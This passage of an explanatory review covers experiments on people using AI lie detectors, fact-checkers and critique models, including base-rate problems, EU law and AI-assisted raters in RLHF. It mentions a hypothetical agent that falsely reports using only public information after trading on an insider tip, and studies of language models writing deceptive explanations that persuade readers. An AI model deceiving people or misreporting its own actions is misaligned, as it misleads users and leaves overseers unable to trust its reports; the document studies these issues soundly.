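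| Always-shown group | Predicted from actual unaided rates | Predicted from 19% for both | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation rate | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Accusation rate after "lie" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Accusation rate after "truth" | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Lie detection rate | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| False accusation rate | 29% | 27% | 24% |

The mixture predicts the number of accusations well but initially predicts less well who was accused. This is likely because the unaided group accused truthful authors more often than liars. That pattern was probably bad luck, since the group's accuracy was not significantly below chance. With the pattern removed, the predictions are close to the results, and the remaining differences are well within sampling error.

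If the explanation is right, showing the verdict to everyone differs little from showing it only to those who ask, because people who would not ask for it ignore it anyway. The always-shown and on-request groups are then effectively two runs of the same experiment, and their average is the best estimate of the results with access, with 35 percent of lies caught and 27 percent of truthful authors accused. The apparent advantage of showing the verdict to everyone would be mostly chance.

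The good fit does not prove the explanation, because the always-shown group would have produced much the same figures if every judge had had a one-in-four chance of adopting an opposing verdict. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by asking all judges whether they want the verdict and then showing it to everyone. If those who declined still accused the same people as they had before seeing it, they were ignoring it.

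Paying for the detector's verdict might also have made people more likely to follow it, because someone who has spent money on advice may feel committed to using it. Von Schenk and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that a free detector might attract more users but be followed less often.

### Shifting the blame

One reason to expect more accusations is that accusers who turn out to be wrong can blame the software instead of answering for the mistake themselves. Von Schenk and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of why askers followed 85 percent of "lie" verdicts.

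Von Schenk and colleagues found little support for the idea that people consult a lie detector to get an excuse for accusing someone. People who asked for the detector's verdict adopted "truth" verdicts as readily as "lie" verdicts. If they had wanted an excuse, they should have been especially willing to adopt "lie" verdicts, since nobody needs an excuse to believe someone. Expecting to feel guilty about a false accusation also did not predict who asked, although guilt should make an excuse more attractive. People were more likely to ask if they thought the detector was better than people and seldom accused the innocent. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people do not use the detector purely to shift blame but also want to judge more accurately and fairly.

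A weakness of the guilt question is that judges answered it after giving their verdict, so those who had already shifted responsibility to the machine might have reported little guilt for that reason.

The judges also had little blame to shift, because they were anonymous, never met the authors and did not have to justify their decisions. A manager who accuses an employee, or an officer who turns a traveller away, may have to defend the decision to a superior or a court, so a machine's verdict could be far more useful to them. A proper test would require some judges to explain their accusations to the author and measure whether this increases the demand for "lie" verdicts.

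### When liars are rare

Half of the statements in the experiment were lies, unlike in most situations where someone might want a detector. The detector caught 81 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 47 percent of the truths. Even if these rates stay the same, a smaller share of its accusations will be correct when lies are rarer, because more of the statements it checks are true.

| Lies among 1,000 statements | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Accuracy of accusations |
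|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 404 | 235 | 63% |
| 200 | 162 | 376 | 30% |
| 50 | 40 | 447 | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 466 | 2% |

With 50 liars in 1,000, the detector makes 487 accusations and 447 of them are false, so about 8 percent are correct. The same figure follows from the odds. A "lie" verdict multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by the lie detection rate divided by the false accusation rate, here 0.81/0.47, or about 1.7. When one statement in twenty is a lie, the odds are 1 to 19 before the verdict and 1.7 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 8 percent. For an accusation to be right more often than wrong at this base rate, the multiplier would have to exceed 19, so a detector that catches 81 percent of lies would have to flag fewer than 4.3 percent of truths.

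Putting a human judge between the detector and the accused does not solve the problem of false accusations. On average, the two groups with access to the detector caught 35 percent of lies and accused 27 percent of truthful authors. At those rates, if a thousand judges each assessed one person and 50 of those people were liars, the judges would catch 9 or 10 more liars than unaided judges would and accuse about 45 more of the 950 honest people. Judges who knew that lies were rare would presumably accuse less often, but the experiment did not test this, because its judges knew that half the statements were lies.

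Screening of staff and travellers has this structure, and tests of AI models can have it too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency responsible for US government background checks has asked for $30.3m over five years. The programme, Polygraph Next, would combine sensors that work at a distance with automated scoring to vet staff and find "insider threats". Congress had not approved the request by late September. In October, Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported critics' objections that such methods lack scientific backing and would compound errors.

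The base rate objection would apply even if the science were sound. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critique of the European Union's experimental border lie detector iBorderCtrl, summarises a 2003 review by the US National Research Council. According to this summary, the review concluded that even a polygraph as good as its sellers claimed would be useless for screening a population with few offenders, because it would produce many false positives.

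Defenders of screening can reply that a flag can select people for a closer look rather than accuse them. In the example with 50 liars, this would spare about half of the thousand people the second check but miss 10 liars. This works if the second check is much more accurate than the first and whoever carries it out does not treat the flag as evidence of guilt.

Institutions that use a detector also need the capacity to check the people it flags. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) examines the EU's screening of airline passenger records, in which officials inspect flagged passengers individually. According to the paper, this system probably could not cope with a false positive rate above 10 percent. Von Schenk and colleagues' detector would flag almost five times as many.

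### Whether access damages trust

Von Schenk and colleagues worry that easy access to lie detectors could spread distrust and deepen polarisation. The experiment supports some premises of their argument much better than others.

The argument starts from the fact that people seldom accuse each other of lying. The unaided judges knew that half of the statements were lies and still accused fewer than one author in five. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths has an even chance of the bonus whatever the verdict, but believing the author saves that person £1 on average. Generosity could therefore explain the result even if the judges were not credulous. On the other hand, unaided judges in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment called about 23 percent of similar statements lies, although an accusation cost the writers nothing. The two experiments collected verdicts differently, but the comparison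 suggests that concern for the author's pay made at most a modest difference.

Another premise is that this restraint is valuable because false accusations hurt both the accused, who gets a reputation as a liar, and the accuser, who has to answer for the mistake. This is plausible even without laboratory evidence. But restraint also protects liars, since unaided judges let 84 percent of the lies pass.

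The detector in this experiment did weaken restraint, raising the accusation rate by 11 to 13 points. But the effect depends on how often a detector flags statements, and this one flagged 64 percent of them, far more than people would have. If askers had followed a detector that flagged fewer than about 28 percent just as closely, they would have accused fewer people than they did without any verdict. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has considerable control over whether access increases accusations.

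The argument also depends on the effect growing as detectors spread. In their working paper, von Schenk and colleagues simulated this and found that more than half of all authors would be accused once 90 percent of judges used the detector. The simulation assumes that new users would follow the verdict as faithfully as the third who chose to pay for it, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that everybody else ignores it. Judges who were always shown the verdict accused only 30 percent of authors. For the rate to reach 50 percent, people would have to change their attitude to detectors as well as have access to them. That may well happen as the tools become familiar, but the experiment cannot show it.

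Finally, more accusations would have to produce more distrust, and there is no evidence either way. Judges spent about four minutes on the task and had no further dealings with the person they judged. Von Schenk and colleagues acknowledge that such social effects may build up slowly and that experiments like theirs measure them poorly.

They also give the main reply to their worry, which is that reasonably accurate accusations could discourage lying and so make people more trustworthy. If enough potential liars were deterred, people might trust each other more, with good reason.

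Lying changes a person's risk of being accused from F, the false accusation rate, to D, the lie detection rate. If being accused causes a loss of c, lying adds (D − F) × c to the person's expected losses, and it is deterred only if this exceeds the gain from the lie. A rise in accusations that affects liars and honest people equally leaves D − F unchanged, so it does nothing to deter lying.

By this measure, unaided judges provided no deterrent, since they accused liars 7 points less often than truthful authors. Judges who always saw the detector's verdict accused liars 13 points more often than truthful authors, and those who could request it accused liars 2 points more often, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. The detector alone would have produced a difference of 34 points. At £1 per accusation, a truthful author in the two groups with access lost 24 to 31 pence on average,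 and a liar lost only 2 to 13 pence more.

A more accurate detector, or judges who used this one better, would change the balance. The reply also depends on liars knowing about the detector and being unable to learn to write in a way that gets past it. The experiment could not test any of this, because the people who wrote the statements lied or told the truth as instructed.

### How far the result can be trusted

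Because the experiment refused some requests for the detector's verdict, it can separate the effect of seeing a verdict from the character of the people who want one, which most deception experiments cannot do. Its weaknesses are that it tested only one price, one detector and one kind of statement, and that all the judges were Americans recruited online. Each judge also made a single judgment and learned only afterwards whether it was right. Somebody who used this detector every day would discover that it is wrong a third of the time, and might follow it less closely.

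No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The team's earlier experiment supports the main findings, but the same researchers ran it with similar materials. The later study by Loconte and colleagues is not a replication because it had no unaided group.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) varies how much judges know about the detector, which von Schenk and colleagues held constant. The researchers used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. Participants first guessed who was honest, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The researchers selected transcripts so that the adviser was right in 20, 40 or 60 percent of cases, and told only some participants how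 accurate it was.

The adviser that was 60 percent accurate improved people's guesses whether or not they knew its accuracy. The adviser that was 20 percent accurate made people guess significantly worse than they had on their own, unless they were told its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied on bad advisers because they expected AI to be better at the task than it was.

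This suggests that von Schenk and colleagues' askers might have followed a worthless detector almost as faithfully if they had been given the same assurance that it was better than people. But we can't use the show to measure how this would affect the number of accusations. Every guess declares one contestant honest and the other two liars, so the accusation rate is two thirds whatever the adviser recommends.

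### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act allows police and border authorities to use "polygraphs or similar tools" but classes them as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, which include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not lie detection.

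The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance includes, among its examples of lie detectors, systems that analyse a suspect's facial expressions or pupils during an interrogation to assess the credibility of the answers. These systems do not qualify for the Act's exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* guidance mentions a system that gives a border guard a credibility indicator during an interview, and one that analyses visa applicants' voices. Software that only transcribes or translates an interview does not count as a lie detector. The Commission published a draft of its general guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026.

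These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply to police and border systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The polygraph provisions cover only tools used by or for public authorities, so they would not apply to the browser extension von Schenk and colleagues imagine, which marks social media posts as lies. In the Commission's border and visa examples, an officer conducts the interview and sees the machine's indicator without asking for it. This is closer to the always-shown condition than to the on-request one, except that the officer may have to justify the decision and will usually be interviewing honest people.

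## Whether explanations and training help judges use the machine

A border guard who has to justify a decision will want to know why the software flagged a traveller. Designers can show reasons with each verdict, or train judges before they start using the software. If accuracy then rises, the improvement could have several causes, which predict different results.

Explanations may teach judges what fake reviews look like, in which case the judges should do better on new reviews even without the machine. Explanations may also help judges spot the machine's mistakes, so that they reject more of its wrong verdicts without rejecting more of its correct ones. Or explanations may only make judges more likely to follow the machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong, as happened when Lai and Tan highlighted words at random. On the hotel reviews, this effect alone would raise accuracy, because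 the machine is much more accurate than the judges.

### Why "Chicago" is deceptive

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether training helps people judge the hotel reviews. In that corpus, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Highlighting the word doesn't explain this to readers. In a preliminary study with 16 engineering students, all 12 who had studied examples with highlighted words were confused about why those words mattered. Several memorised them anyway, including one who said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

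Three larger experiments followed, each with 480 online workers in six groups of 80. Every participant judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. In the first experiment, five groups received training and then judged the reviews without help. Some read guidelines drawn from earlier research, such as that fakes contain more superlatives and that genuine reviews say more about the layout of the room. Others worked through ten examples. For each one, they guessed whether the review was fake, then saw the answer, the classifier's verdict and the ten most influential words, in green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive". One group had both guidelines and examples.

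Training raised accuracy only to about 60 percent, while the classifier reached 86 percent. Of the five groups, only those who read the guidelines and those who saw randomly chosen examples did significantly better than untrained judges. Lai and colleagues also designed a method that selected examples to repeat important words at intervals, but it worked no better than random selection. Of the participants who had both guidelines and examples, 90 percent called the training useful, although they were no more accurate than the other trained groups.

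In the next experiment, all participants received the training, and most groups also had help during the task. Highlighting the ten words in shades of a single colour made no significant difference, but highlighting them in red and green raised accuracy above 70 percent. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy did not significantly improve accuracy further.

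Judges did about as well with coloured words as with an explicit verdict, which Lai and colleagues consider good for human agency. However, the colours reveal much of the verdict. This classifier computes a weighted sum, so a reader who compares the amount and darkness of the red with the green is roughly repeating its addition. Judges may therefore have improved by following the machine with a little more effort. Swapping the colours on some reviews would show how many judges notice.

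Of the 320 participants who saw red and green words, 26 (8 percent) beat the classifier on their own 20 reviews, compared with 2 of the 480 participants in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues see some hope in this difference that people and machines can complement each other, but luck is enough to explain the 8 percent. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the machine 86 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 7 percent of people will beat the machine on a set of 20 reviews.

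The last experiment compared explanations from this simple classifier with explanations from BERT, a neural network that was 91 percent accurate on the same reviews. Participants saw highlighted words but no labels. The simple classifier's words helped them most, and their accuracy reached about 70 percent after training. Lai and colleagues chose BERT's words in two ways, using LIME and using the network's own attention weights. LIME approximates the network's behaviour on a single review with a weighted sum, so words can be coloured red or green according to the label they support. Attention weights, which helped participants least, show how much a word matters but not which label it supports.

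One plausible reason is that the simple classifier gives a word the same weight in every review, so people can learn, for example, that "Chicago" is always red. BERT's use of a word depends on the words around it, and ten coloured words capture less of its calculation. People can thus learn more from the explanations of a less accurate classifier, though this does not mean that judges should prefer its verdicts. If participants had also seen the labels, BERT's higher accuracy might have made up for its poorer explanations.

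A judge who understood why "Chicago" matters could correct the machine. In a review of a New York hotel, the word may be part of a specific comparison with another trip, which would suggest real experience. Someone who had only memorised that "Chicago" signals deception would repeat the machine's error. Participants had no chance to make such corrections because every review in the experiments was of a Chicago hotel. The classifier also happened to be right on all ten training examples, so participants never saw it fail during practice.

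### Practising on the detector's mistakes

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) deliberately showed people the detector's failures. Their 234 participants judged hotel reviews, saw BERT's prediction with words coloured by LIME, and then judged again. They did this for ten reviews, went through eight practice reviews, and then did it for another ten. The detector was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, but participants did not know its accuracy.

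Of these, 177 practised by "debugging" the detector. They corrected the colours of misleading words, said whether the verdict was right, and then learned the answer. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table shows how the debugging group did before and after practice.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Correct opposing advice adopted | 38% | 30% |
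| Wrong opposing advice adopted | 36% | 39% |

These participants could hardly tell good advice from bad at the start (a d′ of about 0.05) and did no better afterwards (about −0.2). They adopted slightly more wrong advice, but the increase is not significant, since each person saw only two wrong verdicts in each set. They did, however, reject more of the advice that would have helped them.

Seeing errors can easily have this effect, because a mistake shows that the machine is fallible and so gives judges a reason to doubt all of its verdicts. To single out the wrong verdicts, a judge has to know what they have in common. The practice probably taught judges little about this, because He and colleagues chose at random which practice reviews came with wrong advice. The practice also made the detector look worse than it was, since four of the eight practice verdicts were wrong.

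Doubting the machine in general makes judges less accurate when the machine is better than they are. Suppose unaided judges are right on 60 percent of reviews and the machine on 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 reviews, they would disagree 32 times when the machine is right and 12 times when it is wrong. If judges became 10 percentage points less willing to switch to the machine's verdict, they would lose 3.2 correct verdicts and gain 1.2, a net loss of 2.

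He and colleagues also suspect that the detector made a bad first impression. Participants whose practice began with the detector's wrong verdicts adopted 43 percent of its correct opposing advice before the practice and 29 percent after. But the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, one of which had no debugging practice, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. Both before and after, participants thought the detector was right on about six reviews in ten. The practice clearly did not improve discrimination, but it is less certain that it did harm.

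A fairer test would use errors that share a recognisable feature and occur about as often as in real use. Even then, judges might not do better. Cabrera and colleagues warned people exactly which kinds of review the machine got wrong, but accuracy on those reviews did not significantly improve.

### Reasons written by a language model

Coloured words leave the reader to guess at the reasoning, but a language model can give reasons in full sentences, which may be easier to evaluate but also more persuasive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check factual claims, half of them true, that other people had written to fool readers. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, used passages from Wikipedia to write a short paragraph explaining whether each claim was true. Its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

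Five groups of 16 people judged claims, each with different help. Unaided people were right about 59 percent of the time, those who read the model's explanation 74 percent, and those who read the Wikipedia passages themselves 73 percent. People took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. These two groups had similar accuracy but made very different kinds of mistakes.

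| What the judge saw besides the claim | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

When the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. Si and colleagues conclude that people trust such explanations too much. Their participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, and many found the explanations convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

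The last column of the table measures how well people's answers separated the model's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. It applies the formula for discrimination to all verdicts, not only to disagreements. The figure rose from 0.25 to 0.74 with the explanation, but would have stayed low or fallen if the explanation had only persuaded people. Of those who gave the right answer despite a wrong explanation, 41 percent had noticed that the text contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then listing facts that supported it. With only 16 people in each group, the gain is uncertain, and the differences between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

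To prevent blind trust, participants were shown two paragraphs by GPT-3.5, one defending the claim and one attacking it, and had to choose. They did much better than with a single explanation when that explanation was wrong, and worse when it was right. Discrimination was practically the same, so the second argument seems to have made people less willing to accept the model's answer but no better at recognising its errors. At these accuracies, two arguments are better than one only if the model is wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

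When people explained how they chose between the two arguments, about a quarter of the reasons they gave were that both arguments reached the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when instructed to, which revealed the correct answer. A more capable model might not leave this clue.

### Arguments for a false verdict

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations written to mislead, whereas GPT-3.5's errors were accidental. They had GPT-3, an older model, complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for real and fake news headlines, and kept 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. The 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the AI's feedback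 and could revise their ratings. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw an explanation, while others saw only the word "true" or "false".

Danry and colleagues estimate that a false label alone raised belief in fake headlines by 0.7 points and lowered belief in real ones by 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in fake headlines by another 0.3 points and lowered belief in real ones by another 0.7. This is good evidence that the explanations themselves persuaded people, because both groups received the same wrong verdict and only one received reasons for it.

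Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty or emotional content might be responsible. Another possible explanation is that people take a weighted average of their own rating and the AI's. Suppose a reader rates a real headline 3.5 and gives the AI a weight of 0.4. Honest feedback that points towards 5 moves the rating by 0.6, and deceptive feedback that points towards 1 moves it by 1.0. If people's first ratings lean the right way, false feedback is further from those ratings and so moves them more, even if it is no more convincing.

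Readers were somewhat less persuaded by logically invalid explanations, meaning those whose claims would not establish the verdict even if true. Belief in fake headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, but validity made no significant difference for real headlines. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who said they knew the topic were slightly more inclined to believe fake headlines after a deceptive explanation.

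The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) uses explanations that the researchers selected as GPT-3's best, so a random sample might have persuaded less. Its labels also deserve some caution, because one of its trivia examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange.

### When the reader can check the reasons

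Newer models write better prose, but their explanations are not reliably more useful. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive styles seemed to make people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants did not learn which explanations to distrust, even though they saw the right answer after every case.

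In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 participants judged the prices of used cars, written explanations made people follow the AI's advice more, whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right. People also followed the advice more when they could see that the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, although the researchers had designed the study so that the advice was equally likely to be correct whether or not the assessments agreed.

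Explanations did help people tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones on logic questions from the LSAT. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5 percent of its correct answers and corrected 27.5 percent of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent, and people's overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. These figures imply that the AI alone was right 60 percent of the time, so people with explanations were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

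The difference most likely arises because readers can check a logical argument against the question in front of them, but not whether a stranger's education and marital status really indicate a high income. As with the quoted court documents, reasons are most useful when verifying them is easier than doing the task. Even then they do not always help, since Bansal and colleagues found no extra benefit from explanations on LSAT questions in 2021. In the newer experiment, explanations written by experts helped much less than the language model's, so quality evidently matters too.

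Links to sources can make an answer easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. The paper also describes a trial with 400 people in which disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words sometimes reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people choose when to follow the AI. A general warning, like practice with the detector's errors, applies to both good and bad advice.

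Most reasons that a lie detector can give are hard to verify as signs of lying. A reader can confirm that a review mentions "Chicago" or contains few details, but not that either means the writer is lying. A detector could be more helpful by pointing to a claim the judge can check. If it flagged a tube journey from Stansted, for example, the judge could look at a map.

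## People judging AI answers with the help of AI

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge something another person had written. Companies that develop AI models also pay people, usually called raters, to judge what the models write. A rater may have to decide which of two answers is better, whether a sentence is accurate, or whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) behaved safely. As answers have grown longer and more technical, developers have started giving raters an AI assistant, which makes each rater an aided judge.

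### How a rater's mistakes reach the model

Developers use ratings to evaluate and train models. The best-known method of training with ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare several answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. Developers then adjust the original model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

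Random errors by careless raters do limited damage because they largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but systematic errors do not cancel out. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model learns that preference, and training then makes the original model sound confident whether or not it is right.

An AI assistant can make raters' errors more systematic, because everyone who sees the same wrong verdict may make the same mistake. Suppose three raters each misjudge a quarter of the answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong 16 percent of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 25 percent of the time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) assume that raters who catch more errors will produce a better model, but warn that an assistant may add consistent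 new biases that make training worse.

### False answers and dishonest answers

An answer is false if it does not match the facts. It is dishonest if it presents as true something that conflicts with the model's own information, or omits some of that information to mislead. If a model gives the wrong birth year because of an error in its training data, its answer is false but honest. An example of a dishonest answer is an agent's report that it used only public information when it bought shares on an insider tip.

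In the experiments on weekend plans, a false description was always a lie, because everybody who gave one knew that it was false. AI models make many honest mistakes, so a false sentence from a model is not necessarily a lie. A rater can check a birth year by looking it up, but to identify a lie the rater would need to know what information the model had when it answered, which no website records. Most experiments with aided raters measure only whether they notice false answers.

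### Quotations work better than verdicts

The most detailed of these experiments comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each already labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, with the most common verdict taken as its answer and the share of runs that agreed taken as its confidence. The fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters, who could do their own research online.

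Jain and colleagues then focused on the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower. They gave different parts of its output to separate groups of about 72 raters. The table shows how seven kinds of help changed raters' accuracy compared with no help. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Where the fact-checker was right | Where it was wrong |
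|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

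Across all 280 sentences, only the search results with quotations significantly raised raters' accuracy. Where the fact-checker was right, they raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with them and 61.5 percent without. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still where the fact-checker was right (84 to 86 percent), but they lost this advantage by following it where it was wrong.

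The quotations raised discrimination (d′) from about 0.85 to 1.2 when it was calculated over all verdicts, as in the experiment with Wikipedia passages. Raters with quotations were therefore better at separating the fact-checker's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, although they never saw the verdicts. A quotation can be useful even when the fact-checker draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can compare it with the sentence and reach a different conclusion.

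*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar result for people checking answers that an AI had extracted from documents. Participants who saw retrieved passages were faster than those who had the full document, and about as accurate. A language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also saved time, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

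### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues also tested using the fact-checker's verdicts where its confidence was high and people's verdicts on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the fact-checker was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters 71.3 percent. Using the raters' votes there raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. When the raters had quotations, their majority vote was right 84.5 percent of the time and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, higher than either the raters or the fact-checker achieved alone.

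The same division of labour had failed on Kleinberg and Verschuere's statements about plans, probably because those judges had only the statement, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web.

The 91.3 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The raters with quotations also took part later than the unaided raters in the comparison, and many may have had practice by then. Practice evidently helped, since unaided raters judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly in a third round, up from 75.1 percent in the first. Dividing the work between the AI and these third-round raters gave 90.3 percent, even though the raters had no assistance.

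Quotations did not significantly help these practised raters, and the fact-checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help. Perhaps they had learned to find the relevant pages themselves, so the quotations mostly repeated what they already knew. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the form of assistance as raters improve.

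Other experiments have gained little or nothing from dividing work between people and AI by confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions and the raters' majority vote on 49.9 percent. The best division between them scored 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Such a division works only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the machine on those cases. On three sets of questions about deceptive behaviour, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance (an AUC of about 0.5).

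### Critiques that find real and imaginary problems

A critique is a list of problems in an answer, written by a person or a model. Every item claims that something is wrong, so a critique is more like an accusation than a quotation is. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique programs written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle errors into the programs and described them, which made it easy to tell whether a critique had found the error. The programmers then ranked several critiques, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF.

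To test CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had programmers write critiques with and without it. These programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The aided programmers started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments but seldom added their own. Other programmers then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them.

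On programs in which an earlier rater had already found an error, programmers aided by CriticGPT covered the serious problems much more fully than unaided programmers, but no more fully than CriticGPT alone. Unaided programmers invented the fewest problems, CriticGPT alone invented the most, and aided programmers fell in between. Programmers with CriticGPT's help thus reported more problems but also more false ones, as accusations and false accusations rose together in some of the experiments on human lies.

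The programmers nevertheless improved on what CriticGPT could do alone. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT more or less cautious, but no setting produced critiques as complete as those from a programmer and CriticGPT together with so few spurious complaints. A programmer can check whether a complaint is justified by reading the line of code in question. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, by contrast, judges who could move the slider by at most 10 points did little better than the algorithm alone would have with a higher threshold.

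When raters directly compared critiques for overall quality, they preferred those by programmers working with CriticGPT to those by unaided programmers 60.4 percent of the time. They preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to the unaided ones 62.8 percent of the time, so programmers working with CriticGPT had no clear advantage over CriticGPT alone on this measure.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24 percent of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers as severely. Some of this increase must reflect real errors that the first rater missed. But the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem,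 which were probably worse than average, and the second raters may have believed some invented problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing problems that CriticGPT made up.

An experiment with a known right answer was less encouraging. Programmers had 20 minutes to identify which of two solutions to a difficult contest problem was correct, without running the code. One solution had passed the official tests and the other had failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve the programmers' accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the solutions were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct one.

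CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. The blog also describes a newer code reviewer that can consult a whole project. Developers can instruct this reviewer to report everything or only serious errors that are certain, so they still have to choose between missed errors and false alarms. But GPT-5.1-Codex found more real errors than GPT-5, and a larger share of its comments were justified.

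### Research that confirms a wrong answer

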